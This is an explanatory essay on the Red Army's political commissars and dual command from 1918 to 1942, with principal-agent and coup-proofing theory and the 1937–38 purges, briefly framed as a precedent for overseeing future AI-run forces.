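# Political Commissars and Dual Command: What Close Political Monitoring Costs an Army, from the Red Army to AI-Run Forces

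## What was a political commissar, and how did dual command work?

A political commissar was a party representative whom the Soviet government assigned to supervise a military commander and run political work among the troops. The Red Army used commissars, on and off, from 1918 to 1942. When commissars held full powers, a commander's orders were not valid without the commissar's approval, and both men answered for the unit. Historians call this dual command. Under the alternative, unity of command (in Russian, *edinonachalie*), one person commands a unit and answers for it. Whenever the Soviet government switched to unity of command, it kept a political officer in the unit as the commander's subordinate.

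Political commissars existed before the Soviet state. Cliff, in *Trotsky*, a sympathetic biography of the Red Army's founder, cites those in the armies of the French Revolution in the 1790s and those of Alexander Kerensky, who headed the Russian government that Lenin's Bolshevik party overthrew in 1917. Kerensky's commissars served only with the highest commands and had little to do. The Bolsheviks put theirs next to commanders from the top of the army down to the company, and gave them a say over orders.

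Dual command has since become the standard example of a ruler giving up fighting power to keep political control. It is also one of the few precedents for how to supervise an armed force in which AI systems make most of the decisions that officers and soldiers make now. Nobody has built such a force, but whoever does may well start where the Bolsheviks did, with a capable subordinate whose loyalty they can't be sure of.

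### An army under officers the party feared

In February 1917 the Russian imperial army had nine million men under arms. By the end of the year most of them had gone home. Cliff, citing an official Soviet history, puts the number of soldiers who stayed with the revolution at between 30,000 and 50,000. In February 1918 Germany resumed its advance into Russia, and the Bolsheviks had to sign a peace that gave up Ukraine, Poland, Finland and the Baltic states. By that summer they were fighting a civil war against the Whites, a loose group of armies under former imperial generals.

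The party's first idea for keeping an army loyal was control from below. In April 1917 Lenin wrote that soldiers should elect their officers, and that people chosen by the soldiers should supervise every step an officer took. Under a decree of December 1917, squads, companies and regiments elected their own commanders, and congresses of delegates elected the generals. Elections suited small bands of factory volunteers but not a mass army, and the Red Army quickly became one, growing from nearly 200,000 men in April 1918 to some 725,000 in July and three million by the end of 1919. Most of the newcomers were peasant conscripts, many of them unwilling. Cliff's figures for the year to January 1920 include 2.8 million deserters, though nine in ten had ignored their call-up.

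Leon Trotsky, who took over as war commissar in March 1918, ended the elections and called up the old officers. The Bolsheviks referred to them as "military specialists", which avoided the word officer. Trotsky argued that turning them away would be as stupid as scrapping factory machines because capitalists had once owned them. (Cliff, who admires Trotsky, objects to the comparison: machines don't hold grudges.)

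The specialists soon held most of the important posts. Trotsky later admitted that they made up 76 percent of the command and administrative staff in December 1918. *Commanders in the Red Army*, a page on the hobby history site Pygmy Wars, cites the historian Aleksandr Kavtaradze's calculation that, over the whole civil war, former tsarist officers made up 85 percent of front commanders, 82 percent of army commanders and 70 percent of division commanders. The party could not replace them. Cliff counts 48,409 former officers who entered the Red Army during the war, but only about 13,000 new commanders who finished the army's own courses in 1918 and 1919. By his figures, about 95 percent of all commanders did not belong to the Communist Party.

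Some of them did change sides. In July 1918 M. A. Murav'ev, who commanded the whole Eastern Front, mutinied, a case that *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s* (2016) treats as one of the best-known betrayals of the war. Cliff writes that former officers often committed treason, and did so more often when the Red Army was losing. Commanders of regiments, divisions and even armies went over to the Whites, sometimes with their troops.

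The rest were not secret Whites, though. The historian Andrei Ganin has traced the careers of the old army's General Staff officers, its most highly trained group. Tarasov's review of that work, *Andrei GANIN, Kadry General´nogo shtaba v period Grazhdanskoi voiny v Rossii 1917–1922*, reports that 39.3 percent of them served the Reds and 46.6 percent the Whites, with the rest in national armies such as Ukraine's. Only a minority chose a side out of conviction. The others wanted to go on soldiering, had families to feed, or happened to live where one side was in control. Some who served the Reds privately hoped that the regime would dissolve or turn into something else.

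An officer who had joined for the rations might serve well for years or leave the day the front collapsed, and the party could not tell from his record which he would do. Trotsky responded partly with threats. In July 1918 he announced that officers who refused to serve would go to concentration camps. In September he ordered the army to keep a register of officers' families, so that anyone thinking of defecting would know that his wife and children would be left behind as hostages. But these threats worked only from a distance, so the party also wanted someone physically present with the officer.

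### Who signed, and who could refuse

*Trotsky on the Role of Military Commissars* (Trotsky, 1918), a decree that the newspaper Izvestia printed on 6 April, called the commissar the direct political agent of Soviet power in the army and made his person inviolable. The design depended on separating two kinds of judgement. The commander decided military questions and alone answered for the success of a battle order, while the commissar judged whether the commander had given the order in good faith.

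Suppose a division commander wants to pull his troops back behind a river. Under the decree the order would have gone through these steps:

1. The commander, usually a military specialist, drafts it. He does so with the commissar's knowledge, and the commissar has seen the same reports and dispatches.
2. The commissar reads the draft. If he countersigns, he vouches that the commander has operational reasons for the withdrawal and not counter-revolutionary ones. He does not vouch that withdrawing is a good idea.
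3. If he thinks the withdrawal is an honest mistake, he may not stop it. He reports his objection to the military council above the division.
4. If he has grounds to believe that the commander means to help the enemy, he can stop it.
5. Once he has signed, the order has the force of law. The commissar now has to make sure the troops carry it out to the letter, with all the authority of the state at his disposal.

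At the higher levels, a council ran each army or front. It had at least three members, the commander and two political workers, and its orders needed the signatures of the military members and at least one commissar. So a commissar who sent an objection upward was appealing to a body where political workers could outnumber the military members.

On paper this is a fairly modest power. The commissar of 1918 had no general veto, though he is often described as having one. *The Zampolit, the Commander and Unity of Command* (Connolly, 1981), a study by a US Army major at the army's Russian Institute, describes commissars as countersigning all military orders, with the right to countermand them and even to arrest commanders for acts they deemed counter-revolutionary. The decree contains no explicit power of arrest, though a commissar could easily have read one into the authority Trotsky gave him.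 In both accounts, commissars were meant to step in over suspected treason, not bad generalship.

Bad generalship and treason could look the same to a commissar. A cautious commander, a frightened one, and a traitor might all order a withdrawal from a strong position. Most commissars had no military training, yet the decree left them to decide whether their grounds for suspicion were good enough. Trotsky also threatened dismissal and prosecution for commissars who knowingly tolerated disobedience, but set no penalty for those who blocked sound orders.

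Within months, Trotsky saw commissars overstepping their role. After a run of betrayals in 1918, he complained that some were treating honest specialists as traitors and others were taking over command and operations. He warned that "the confusing of powers and duties kills the sense of responsibility", by which he meant that if two people decide, neither feels responsible for the result.

His further guidance gave commissars different rights in different areas. They had the fewest in operations, where they could advise and supervise but not command, since a unit in battle can't have two commanders. In supply, administration and organisation, the commissar and the commander had practically equal rights and had to work together. The commissar led political education. The two were to refer disagreements on minor practical matters up the chain for a ruling. If they disagreed day after day about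 essentials, the army should work out which one was at fault and remove him.

The two men therefore had separate superiors. The commander answered to the commander above him. The commissar sent his objections to the higher military council, and he also belonged to a political hierarchy. At first this was headed by an All-Russian Bureau of Military Commissars, which, according to the April decree, coordinated the commissars' work and answered their requests. From 1919 the army's Political Administration replaced it, working under the guidance of the party's Central Committee. Political instructors in the companies (*politruks*) answered to the commissar at the next level up, and so on to the top. Much of their work was unrelated to checking orders, such as setting up schools, teaching soldiers to read, and lecturing on the party's beliefs.

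### Commissars, party cells and special sections

The Soviet state watched its army through the Political Administration and its commissars, through Party cells, and through the secret police. These channels had different members and different bosses, and a reform that weakened the commissars could leave the other two unchanged. People often use "the commissars" as shorthand for all of this monitoring.

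A party cell was the branch of the Communist Party inside a unit. Its members were ordinary soldiers and sailors as well as commanders and political workers, and subordinates could criticise their superiors in its meetings. Cliff counts 180,000 Communists in the army in October 1919 and 280,000, half of the whole party, in 7,000 cells at the end of the fighting. An order to the western front in May 1920 called for a Communist in every platoon, section and squad to watch the mood of the men nearest to him and explain the aims of the war.

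In principle, party membership gave a soldier no extra rights. Trotsky insisted on this in an order of December 1918, and in 1919 he ordered that Communists who committed military offences should get twice the punishment of anyone else. But a party cell could influence a commander without formal rights over him or a countersignature. If he belonged to the party, he had to attend meetings where a stoker or a private could criticise how he ran things. If he did not, his subordinates could discuss him in his absence.

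The special sections belonged to the secret police, then called the Cheka. They worked inside the army but had their own chain of command, which bypassed both the commander and the commissar. *Army subversion in the Civil War and the 1920s* explains them as a response to betrayals by military specialists such as Murav'ev. The Cheka worried most that Whites were posing as specialists to get into the Red Army, and in 1919 its head, Feliks Dzerzhinskii, reported that some had already reached command positions. Murav'ev was commanding a front when he mutinied, three months after the commissar decree. A commissar could check the orders a commander showed him, but he was little help against a commander who had stopped asking for his signature.

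A Red Army commander in 1919 might have had a commissar reading his orders, a party cell discussing his conduct, and an informer writing to the Cheka about his friends. Only the commissar's role was part of dual command. The distinction matters when historians try to estimate how much dual command harmed the army, because the cells and the special sections also operated in years when the commissar's signature was not required.

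### On and off, 1918 to 1942

Trotsky meant dual command to be temporary. During the civil war he wrote of a future in which one person would be both military leader and political teacher, and the army drafted its early service regulations with one-man command in mind. Lenin took the same view of factories and offices, telling a congress in 1920 that practical management should be given to one comrade who would be individually responsible for it.

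In 1925 Mikhail Frunze, who succeeded Trotsky at the head of the army's Revolutionary Military Council, ended the requirement that commissars countersign every order. Under one version of the new system, a commander who belonged to the party also took over the political role. Under the other, the commander had a subordinate assistant for political work, who countersigned only orders on party matters. But the company political instructor remained independent of the company commander on political questions.

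Connolly describes how Frunze switched the army to single command unit by unit, according to how far the party trusted each commander. The reform was possible because the officer corps had changed. By 1925 well over three quarters of corps commanders were party members, as were almost half of the commanders of companies, regiments and divisions. Cliff puts the share outside the party during the civil war at 95 percent, so the change was very fast. The party no longer needed a commissar to watch each commander because it had started to promote its own members or recruit existing commanders into the party.

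The later dates follow in the table. The reasons for each reversal belong to the history of the purges and of the war.

| Date | Change | Whose approval an order needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1918 | Trotsky's decree sets up dual command | Commander and commissar |
| From 1925 | Frunze's reforms bring in unity of command, unit by unit | Commander alone in reformed units |
| May 1937 | The government restores dual command as it purges the officer corps | Commander and commissar |
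| August 1940 | The government ends dual command | Commander alone, with a political deputy under him |
| July 1941 | The government restores dual command after the German invasion | Commander and commissar |
| October 1942 | The government ends dual command for good | Commander alone, with a political deputy under him |

Dual command was in force for roughly half of these twenty-four years, or a bit more if one counts the units that waited longest for Frunze's reform. The boundaries between the periods are unclear. Connolly writes that unity of command was in effect in all units by 1931, but also that the army put the principle aside as it grew from 586,000 men in 1927 to 1.4 million in 1937, and that commissars came back during this expansion. The government formally restored the post on 10 May 1937, giving political officers back the title and the power to countersign orders, but they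 had probably gained influence in the units some time before then.

The reason for having commissars had also changed by 1937. In 1918 they supervised officers commissioned by the tsar, but by 1937 the commanders were largely party members, if the 1925 figures are any guide. Connolly thinks the commissars of this period held more power than commanders, though the two were formally equal in rank, and writes that most commanders feared and distrusted them. "Dual command" therefore covers quite different arrangements, of which the limited veto in Trotsky's decree is the mildest.

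### Daily practice in the army and the Baltic Fleet

Trotsky's complaints about his own commissars are a slightly better guide than the decrees to how they worked day to day. During the civil war he described what he called the grumbler-commissar, who arrived in a regiment determined to impose stricter control before he knew anybody there. When the regiment resisted, the commissar blamed the commanders, the senior commissars, the army's council and the regulations, and soon lost his post. Trotsky thought such men were a small but familiar minority. He firmly rejected the idea that commissars needed wider powers, and thought the skill lay in using the powers they had without disrupting other people's work.

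A commissar could also become too friendly with the commander. Cliff quotes a letter of October 1920 in which Trotsky said it was no secret that commanders and commissars often took leave under the guise of official missions. His example was the deputy head of a division's ordnance depot, who was given a seven-day mission to see his wife home, while some of the soldiers guarding the depot had not seen their families for three years. Trotsky worried about the soldiers' resentment, but a commissar who shared in such favours also had a reason to keep quiet about the commander he was there to watch.

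*Building a Red Navy* (Kokosalakis 2022, *Contemporary European History*) examines the political organs of the Baltic Fleet from 1918 to 1940, a period covering the first years of dual command, the Frunze reforms and the restoration of dual command. Kokosalakis argues that party institutions made the fleet a place of political and social activism that had little to do with fighting, and that the party kept promoting this activism even when it was plainly damaging discipline and the chain of command. The damage came from all these institutions together, so it can't be attributed only to the requirement that commissars countersign orders. The fleet also differed from the army, because crews lived in close quarters with their officers and sailors had a reputation for politics that infantry conscripts lacked.

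Kokosalakis argues from the fleet's history that once the party had built its ideology into the structure of the state, retreats for the sake of efficiency became exceptionally hard to carry out. The table above is partial evidence against this, since the government did retreat in 1925, 1940 and 1942. But each of those retreats concerned the commissar's signature, which a decree could remove in a day while leaving the party cells in place.

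## How can close watching make an army fight worse, and why would a ruler accept that?

Each time the Soviet government abolished or restored the commissar's countersignature, it was choosing between a greater risk of a coup and a greater risk of defeat. *The Civil-military Problematique* (Feaver, 1996) describes the basic problem as how to have an army that is both strong and obedient. An army that can stop an invader can also overthrow the government, and many measures that prevent a coup make the army worse at stopping invaders.

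### Feaver's model of watching and obeying

For decades the standard answer came from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who argued in 1957 that a government could avoid this choice by leaving officers free to run military affairs. They would then become professionals, and professionals obey any legitimate government. Peter Feaver thought this did not explain how governments keep officers in line from day to day. His book *Armed Servants* (2003) treats the government as a principal and the army as its agent. In economics, a principal gives a task to an agent, who carries it out and knows more about how it is done, as with an employer and an employee.

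In Feaver's model, the government chooses how intrusively to watch the army. The army then chooses whether to do what the government wants, which Feaver calls working, or something else, which he calls shirking. *Agency Theory*, an article on whether the model suits African states, explains that a general who puts in great effort is still shirking if he pursues his own goals instead of the government's. Foot-dragging counts as shirking, and so does exaggerating a threat to get a bigger budget. A coup is the extreme case, because the general takes the government's place.

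Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, summarises what each side weighs. The more it costs the government to watch, the less intrusively it will do so. Officers consider how likely the government is to catch them, and how likely it is to punish them if it does. In simplified form, an officer complies when

chance of being caught × chance of punishment once caught × harm from the punishment > gain from going his own way.

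A commissar raises the chance that a shirking officer is caught, but this may achieve little if the officer expects little punishment. Feaver dropped economists' usual assumption that a principal automatically punishes an agent it catches, because armies have weapons and attempts to punish officers have set off coups. An officer's gain from shirking depends on how far his wishes differ from the government's. An officer who wants what the government wants gains nothing by shirking, so the government can leave him alone. Frunze's reform of 1925, which gave sole command first to the commanders the party trusted, followed this logic.

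Feaver tested the model on the United States. According to Owens, civilian leaders and officers wanted quite different things during the Cold War, but the officers complied. Watching them took little effort, and they expected punishment for disobedience because an unpopular president, Harry Truman, had fired the popular general Douglas MacArthur. In the 1990s civilians watched intrusively, but the military shirked anyway. The two sides disagreed more than before, and officers doubted that Bill Clinton would punish them.

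New technology can make officers easier to watch, but they may then resist in other ways. In *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, Coletta and Feaver (2006) expect officers who see their autonomy disappearing to bargain more over how many resources the president commits to a crisis.

The monitoring methods Feaver describes range from mild to intrusive. A government can screen officers before promoting them, or promise to interfere less if they behave. It can rely on "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists who complain when something goes wrong. It can send "police patrols", his name for regular audits and inspections. The most intrusive method is to take back delegated authority. In these terms, a party cell worked somewhat like a fire alarm inside the unit, a special section was a police patrol, and the countersignature took back part of the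 commander's authority.

Feaver also lists intrusive monitoring as a punishment, alongside budget cuts, forced retirement, courts martial and, at the extreme, Stalin's purges. Officers value their autonomy, so a ruler who puts a commissar beside every commander punishes the loyal ones too.

Feaver doubted that the model would work unchanged in countries where the army does not accept the government's right to punish it. *Agency Theory* disagrees because a civilian government and an army will compete for control whether or not the army accepts that right. Feaver's doubt applies most strongly to the Red Army of 1918, when a commander could escape punishment by taking his troops over to the Whites. It applies much less to the Red Army of the late 1930s, when the state was shooting officers in large numbers.

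### Why a ruler might prefer a weaker army

A ruler usually has more to fear from a coup than from a lost battle. An article on Nouri al-Maliki, then Iraq's prime minister, carried by Strategic Study India (2014), argues that a leader deposed by his officers faces exile or death, while a military setback rarely brings either. A ruler who cares only about his own survival may therefore sensibly choose an army that fights worse if it is less likely to overthrow him.

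Researchers call the resulting measures coup-proofing. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. Their rulers gave the posts that matter most in a coup to relatives, fellow tribesmen or members of the same sect. They built a second army beside the regular one and set up several security agencies to watch the army and one another. They also gave regular officers good technical training and funded all these measures. The measures protected the rulers. Syria had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970, but Hafez al-Asad, who took power in November 1970, was still president when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeat.

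Quinlivan found that the second armies often had good units, with better weapons and longer training than the regulars. The damage came when a country tried to use all its forces together. Before the 1973 war with Israel, both Egypt and Syria received several hundred modern T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack across the Suez Canal, while Syria gave them to Asad's Republican Guards and to two divisions that it held back from the opening assault. The Syrian divisions that attacked first had surprise and a careful plan, but not the best tanks. The units with the T-62s went in later, in a series of desperate attempts to break through.

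It is hard to prove that coup-proofing caused defeats like this one. Talmadge's doctoral dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness* (2011), points out that earlier studies mostly looked at poor Arab dictatorships fighting rich democracies, so poverty, culture or type of government could also explain who lost. Talmadge instead compared closely matched countries, pairing North with South Vietnam and Iran with Iraq.

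The best evidence comes from comparing units within South Vietnam's army. The country's leaders generally promoted officers for loyalty and restricted training and command, but they treated the 1st Division considerably better. In the war's major battles, that division fought about as well as North Vietnamese units, while the rest of the army generally did poorly. The leaders chose which division to treat well, so it may already have had some advantage. Even so, national wealth or culture can't explain the difference.

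Talmadge's later book, *The Dictator's Army* (2015), concludes that dictators who face serious coup threats tend to waste their military power, while those who face none and have ambitions abroad often run their armies much as democracies do. Talmadge's dissertation also argues that close control is not harmful in itself. Hitler and David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, both controlled their officers intensely, and their armies fought well. Argentina's army under the junta answered to no civilian and collapsed in the Falklands in 1982. Close watching can also mean inspecting training and dismissing cowardly generals. The harm comes from watching for loyalty with powers to block or punish, and Talmadge's checklist for spotting this includes whether commissars can veto battlefield decisions.

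A ruler who fears his officers may also prefer less able ones. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built an early formal model of this choice, in which an able minister is dangerous because he is better at judging whether a plot will succeed. One of them later called it a toy model, good for a rough idea but not for forecasts, in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013). In Zakharov's *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), subordinates choose how loyal to be, given what else they could do if the ruler fell. An able man can hope for a job under the next ruler, so he has less reason to defend this one. This fits the tsar's General Staff officers fairly well, since the Whites were eager to employ them.

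In a newer model by Gehlbach, Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the subordinate can try to seize power himself. Gehlbach previews the result in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*. In the model, rulers generally pick people who are neither too incompetent nor too competent. The exception is a very able ruler, who can risk an able deputy. Kemal Atatürk, for example, kept the gifted İsmet İnönü beside him for most of his fifteen years as president of Turkey.

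Quinlivan's three regimes complicate this, because they improved their officers' technical skills. Quinlivan argues that this made coups less likely, since a well-trained officer can work out how many units a coup would need, how many people would have to know about it, and how easily the security services could find out. On this reasoning, a ruler who watches well can risk having competent subordinates. The Bolsheviks made a similar bet in 1918, when the presence of commissars made it acceptable to put the tsar's former officers in charge of whole armies. Without commissars, those armies might have been led by amateurs instead.

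### Six channels of cost

Close watching can reduce fighting power through six channels. They often operate together, but they have different causes.

*Delay* is the time an order spends waiting for someone else's approval. A commissar in the same dugout might need two minutes to read and sign it, but if he is visiting a regiment ten miles away, it could take hours. *Obstructive monitoring*, an economics article, notes a similar problem in business, where regulators often make firms slow down production so that someone can verify that they are following the rules. A factory loses some output this way. For an army, delay does the most harm when the front is moving fast, because it may lose a bridge it meant to hold while the order waits.

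Dual command divides responsibility, as Trotsky complained early on, so nobody clearly answers for a decision. The commander and the commissar can each blame the other for a bad order, and each can wait for the other to propose a risky one. *Soviet Command and Control in an Historical Context* (Kern, 1981), a US Army captain's thesis, notes that Communist ideology favoured collective leadership, but that attempts to use it in wartime soon ended in a return to individual commanders. Separate chains of command produce the same confusion on a larger scale. Quinlivan cites Iraq's chief of staff in 1990, who later reported that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge.

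*Lost initiative* is the useful action that a commander never takes because acting without orders is dangerous for him. To a suspicious superior, any departure from instructions can look like shirking, even a clever flank attack. The commander may get a medal if the attack succeeds, but if it fails he has to explain why he left his assigned position. Talmadge argues that modern operations, such as attacks that combine tanks, infantry and artillery, depend on junior commanders acting for themselves within a coordinated plan. An army without initiative can still hold a trench or carry out an attack that headquarters planned in advance.

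*More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) shows that better information about an agent can reduce his effort when his pay drops sharply beyond some level of observed shirking. Someone who is unsure how his work will look leaves himself a margin of safety. If he knows exactly what the supervisor sees, he can do just enough to avoid the pay cut. Similarly, a commander who knows that the commissar checks whether he attacked at dawn will attack at dawn even if his troops aren't ready.

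*False reporting* happens when people fear the consequences of bad news. Talmadge calls this a "shoot the messenger" climate, and finds it where rulers collect plenty of information on officers' loyalty but don't want candid accounts of how the army is fighting. Under dual command, the commissar answers for the unit too, so he and the commander have the same reason to describe a rout as an orderly withdrawal. This weakens the check that a second report should give the ruler. Arab Reform Initiative's *Coup-proofing Strategies in Turkey and Egypt* also lists limited information-sharing and a ban on joint operations among the measures of rulers who mainly fear a coup, which leave neighbouring units unable to warn each other.

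*Loss of competent people* includes officers whom the ruler dismisses, imprisons, shoots or never promotes, and able people who refuse to serve under a commissar or leave when they can. The army loses their skill at once, and for years afterwards inexperienced commanders train the next generation. Close watching can reduce this loss if it makes the ruler willing to keep experts he would otherwise dismiss. Whether it does depends on what the watchers do when they find something suspicious.

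Close watching most visibly weakens an army by using up time and staff. Every commissar is an educated man who could be doing another job, and commanders lose hours to his questions and to political meetings. Iraq's Military Security Service had 5,000 members, which Quinlivan considers enough to put agents in every formation and at every level. The monitors need watching too. In June 1973 the Iraqi ruling party's own security chief, Nazim Kzar, nearly carried out a coup, and the regime then multiplied its security agencies. Guarding the ruler also keeps troops from the front. A Republican Guard division seems to have stayed in or near Baghdad throughout the ground war of 1991 while the rest of the army fought in and around Kuwait.

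Delay and divided responsibility come mostly from requiring a commissar to countersign orders, so ending dual command should reduce them. The other harms of monitoring come mostly from what the state does with the information, and they can continue after a political deputy replaces the commissar.

### An invented example

Suppose a ruler is choosing between no monitor, a political deputy who reports on the commander but can't block his orders, and dual command. All the numbers here are invented. Winning the war is worth 100 to the ruler, and a betrayal by the army is worth −200. More intrusive monitoring lowers the chance of victory through the six channels, but it also lowers the chance of betrayal, which depends too on how much the ruler has to fear from his officers.

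| | No monitor | Political deputy | Dual command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of victory | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Chance of betrayal, little fear | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Chance of betrayal, much fear | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The value of each arrangement is the chance of victory times the value of victory, minus the chance of betrayal times its cost. For a deputy when the ruler has little fear, that is 0.66 × 100 − 0.04 × 200 = 58. The same sum for the other combinations, including a war in which victory is worth 400, gives these results:

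| Situation | No monitor | Political deputy | Dual command | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victory worth 100, little fear | 50 | 58 | 51 | Political deputy |
| Victory worth 100, much fear | 10 | 38 | 45 | Dual command |
| Victory worth 400, little fear | 260 | 256 | 216 | No monitor |
| Victory worth 400, much fear | 220 | 236 | 210 | Political deputy |

In the ordinary case, the deputy is the ruler's best choice because he removes most of the risk of betrayal for a small loss of fighting power. Dual command lowers the chance of victory by another 0.11 and the chance of betrayal by only another 0.02. For a fearful ruler, the same loss in the chance of victory lowers the chance of betrayal by 0.09. Since a betrayal does twice as much harm as a victory does good, dual command becomes the best choice.

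When victory matters more to a ruler, he has more reason to loosen his control over the army, and something like this happened in Iraq. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) finds that the Iraqi army fought much better late in its war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein changed his view of the threats he faced and adjusted his policies on promotion, training and command accordingly. Quinlivan describes a meeting in March 1987 at which Saddam and his commanders discussed whether their defensive strategy might lose the war. The regime then expanded the Republican Guard to 28 brigades, too many to fill from Saddam's inner circle, and transferred competent officers into it.

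The last row of the table resembles the Soviet Union in 1941, which was fighting for survival under a ruler who feared his officers. The best choice in that row is a political deputy. But the Soviet government already had political deputies when Germany invaded, and it replaced them with dual command within a month. So the model, with these numbers, does not predict the Soviet decision. Something must be added to the model to explain it, and there are several candidates.

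- Betrayal may cost more in a great war. The example quadrupled the value of victory and left the cost of betrayal at 200, but a general who changes sides during an invasion could open the road to the capital. Dual command overtakes the deputy once betrayal costs about 490. At 600, the values are 100, 180 and 190.
- The ruler may believe that commissars help to win battles, for instance by keeping frightened troops in place. Dual command is best if he puts its chance of victory above 0.615, not at 0.55.
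- He may be more afraid than the example allows. If he thinks that a deputy leaves a 0.28 chance of betrayal, twice the figure in the table, the deputy is worth 208 and dual command 210.

Anyone who can choose the model's numbers freely can use it to justify almost any decision afterwards. The model is still useful for showing what a ruler must have believed for his choice to make sense, and historians can then look for evidence that he believed it.

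### Where the model can mislead

The chances of betrayal in the table are the ruler's estimates, and rulers are often wrong. According to Talmadge's dissertation, Stalin and Mao both exaggerated the threats at home and underrated those abroad. Hitler and Mussolini made the opposite mistake. Hitler's own officers nearly killed him in 1944, and Mussolini's removed him in 1943. In the example with victory worth 100, a ruler who wrongly fears his officers chooses dual command and gets 51 instead of the 58 a deputy would have given him. If he wrongly trusts them, he chooses a deputy and gets 38 instead of the 45 he would have gotten with dual command. Either mistake loses him 7 in this example, so excessive fear isn't automatically the safe one.

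Watching may not correct the mistake either. Quinlivan compares rival security agencies to several sellers competing for a single buyer, and an agency that never finds a plot has little to offer the ruler.

The table also assumes that more watching always means less betrayal. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which uses data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing keeps rulers in office longer but does not necessarily make officers less inclined to attempt a coup. Intrusive watching could make them more inclined, since it punishes people who have done nothing wrong. In the example, dual command has a 0.05 chance of betrayal when the ruler has much to fear. If resentment raised that above 0.085, the deputy would again be the better choice.

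Victory and betrayal also affect each other, although the example treats them separately. Former tsarist officers deserted more often when the Red Army was losing, so commissars who made it lose battles may also have caused some of the defections they were there to prevent.

Finally, the 200 is the ruler's own loss from betrayal. His country might lose much less if officers replaced him, and might even gain. If the loss from betrayal were set low enough in the same calculation, having no monitor would be the best choice in every row, because it always gives the highest chance of winning the war. That choice would mostly benefit soldiers and civilians, who don't decide how closely the ruler watches his generals.

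## What did the purges of 1937–38 do to commanders and to the commissars who watched them?

Between the spring of 1937 and the end of 1938, Stalin's secret police arrested more than half of the Red Army's generals, and the state shot most of those arrested. During the same months the government put a commissar back beside every commander. Commissars had allowed the party to employ officers it distrusted in 1918, but now it was killing such officers even as it brought the commissars back.

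### Commissars return as the arrests begin

In early 1937 Stalin told the party's Central Committee that class struggle would sharpen as the country came closer to socialism. Vladimir Bruz (2025), in *A Comparative Historical Analysis*, a survey of Western and Soviet writing on the commissars, thinks their return followed logically from this claim. The decree came on 10 May. The Council of People's Commissars' *Collection of laws and regulations* (1937) lists it as a single measure that also set up military councils in the military districts. (A people's commissar was a government minister, not a political commissar.)

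By then the arrests had started. Zakharov and Sonin (2025), in *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, count 15 arrests of senior officers in April and 66 in May. Those arrested in May included Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the deputy defence commissar and the army's best-known strategist. On 11 June a closed court sentenced him and seven other commanders to death for plotting with Nazi Germany. The plot did not exist, and the police had forced the confessions. Arrests peaked between June 1937 and January 1938.

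The statute of 15 August 1937 defined the new commissars' duties. Bruz notes that it describes their purpose as political leadership and does not mention supervising commanders. But the commissar now shared equal responsibility with the commander for the unit's combat readiness, mobilisation, weapons and supplies, whereas Trotsky's commissar of 1918 had only vouched for a commander's good faith. The two men jointly appraised every officer and jointly handled appointments, awards, promotions and dismissals. Both signed all orders, although the orders went out in the commander's name.

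The government gave different reasons for these changes over time. On 18 May 1937, *Army Control for Russia*, in New Zealand's Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, reported that the official reasons for the military councils were subversion by Trotsky's supporters and extensive German and Japanese espionage. In 1939 the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, told a party congress that commissars had returned because the army had more equipment and soldiers had greater cultural and political needs. Most Soviet historians repeated some version of his account. According to Bruz's survey, nearly all Western historians connect the commissars with the coming purge. The May 1937 explanation supports them, since the government itself was then talking about traitors.

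Commissars could have helped with a purge in at least two ways. With one in each unit, they could have warned the government of resistance as it prepared to arrest its most powerful commanders. They could also have supervised the replacements, whom the government had promoted in a hurry and barely knew. Both are inferences from the timing, since Stalin left no memoirs and many police files remain closed.

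The commissars did not carry out the purge. Roger Reese, in an article on HistoryNet (2014), attributes about two-thirds of the more than 9,500 arrests to the special sections and the rest to orders from the defence commissariat. Party cells did much of the remaining damage. *The Red Army and the Great Purges*, an earlier chapter by Reese published online in 2009, describes them expelling thousands of officers on their own initiative for knowing the wrong people. The army then discharged those officers. Moscow had called for vigilance, but it did not control the denunciations that followed.

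Some commissars seem not to have realized how much power they had. In April 1938 the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* complained that many still behaved like assistants, passively watching the military specialists work. The civil-war word "specialists" was odd by then, because most commanders had made their careers under the Soviet state.

### The purge of the political officers

Jan Gamarnik, who had run the army's Political Administration since 1929, shot himself on 31 May 1937 when his arrest was near. His successor, Petr Smirnov, held the job for about half a year and then took over the navy, in January 1938 according to Erickson's *Exeunt Omnes*. Smirnov was arrested that summer and shot in February 1939.

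Lower-ranking political officers fared badly too. Bruz cites older Western works reporting that all 17 army commissars, 25 of 28 corps commissars and 34 of 36 brigade commissars were repressed, with at least 20,000 victims among political workers as a whole. The figures by rank need caution because they cover 81 men at the top, while Zakharov and Sonin's data include around 500 political officers of general rank.

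In those data, political officers were about three percentage points more likely to be victims than line officers of the same age and rank, a gap that could be due to chance. The gap widens to between 8 and 12 points after also controlling for ethnicity, family background and career. The two groups faced equal risk early on, but the risk for political officers grew towards the end. Zakharov and Sonin suggest that Stalin needed political officers' cooperation, or at least their inaction, until he had purged the main commanders.

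Reese's figures for a wider group show the opposite pattern. Between January 1937 and the end of 1938, the army discharged 1,336 officers ranked colonel or above and 1,385 political officers of equivalent rank. The police later arrested 800 of the commanders but only 465 of the political officers. A commissar's post probably gave little protection at the top and perhaps some lower down.

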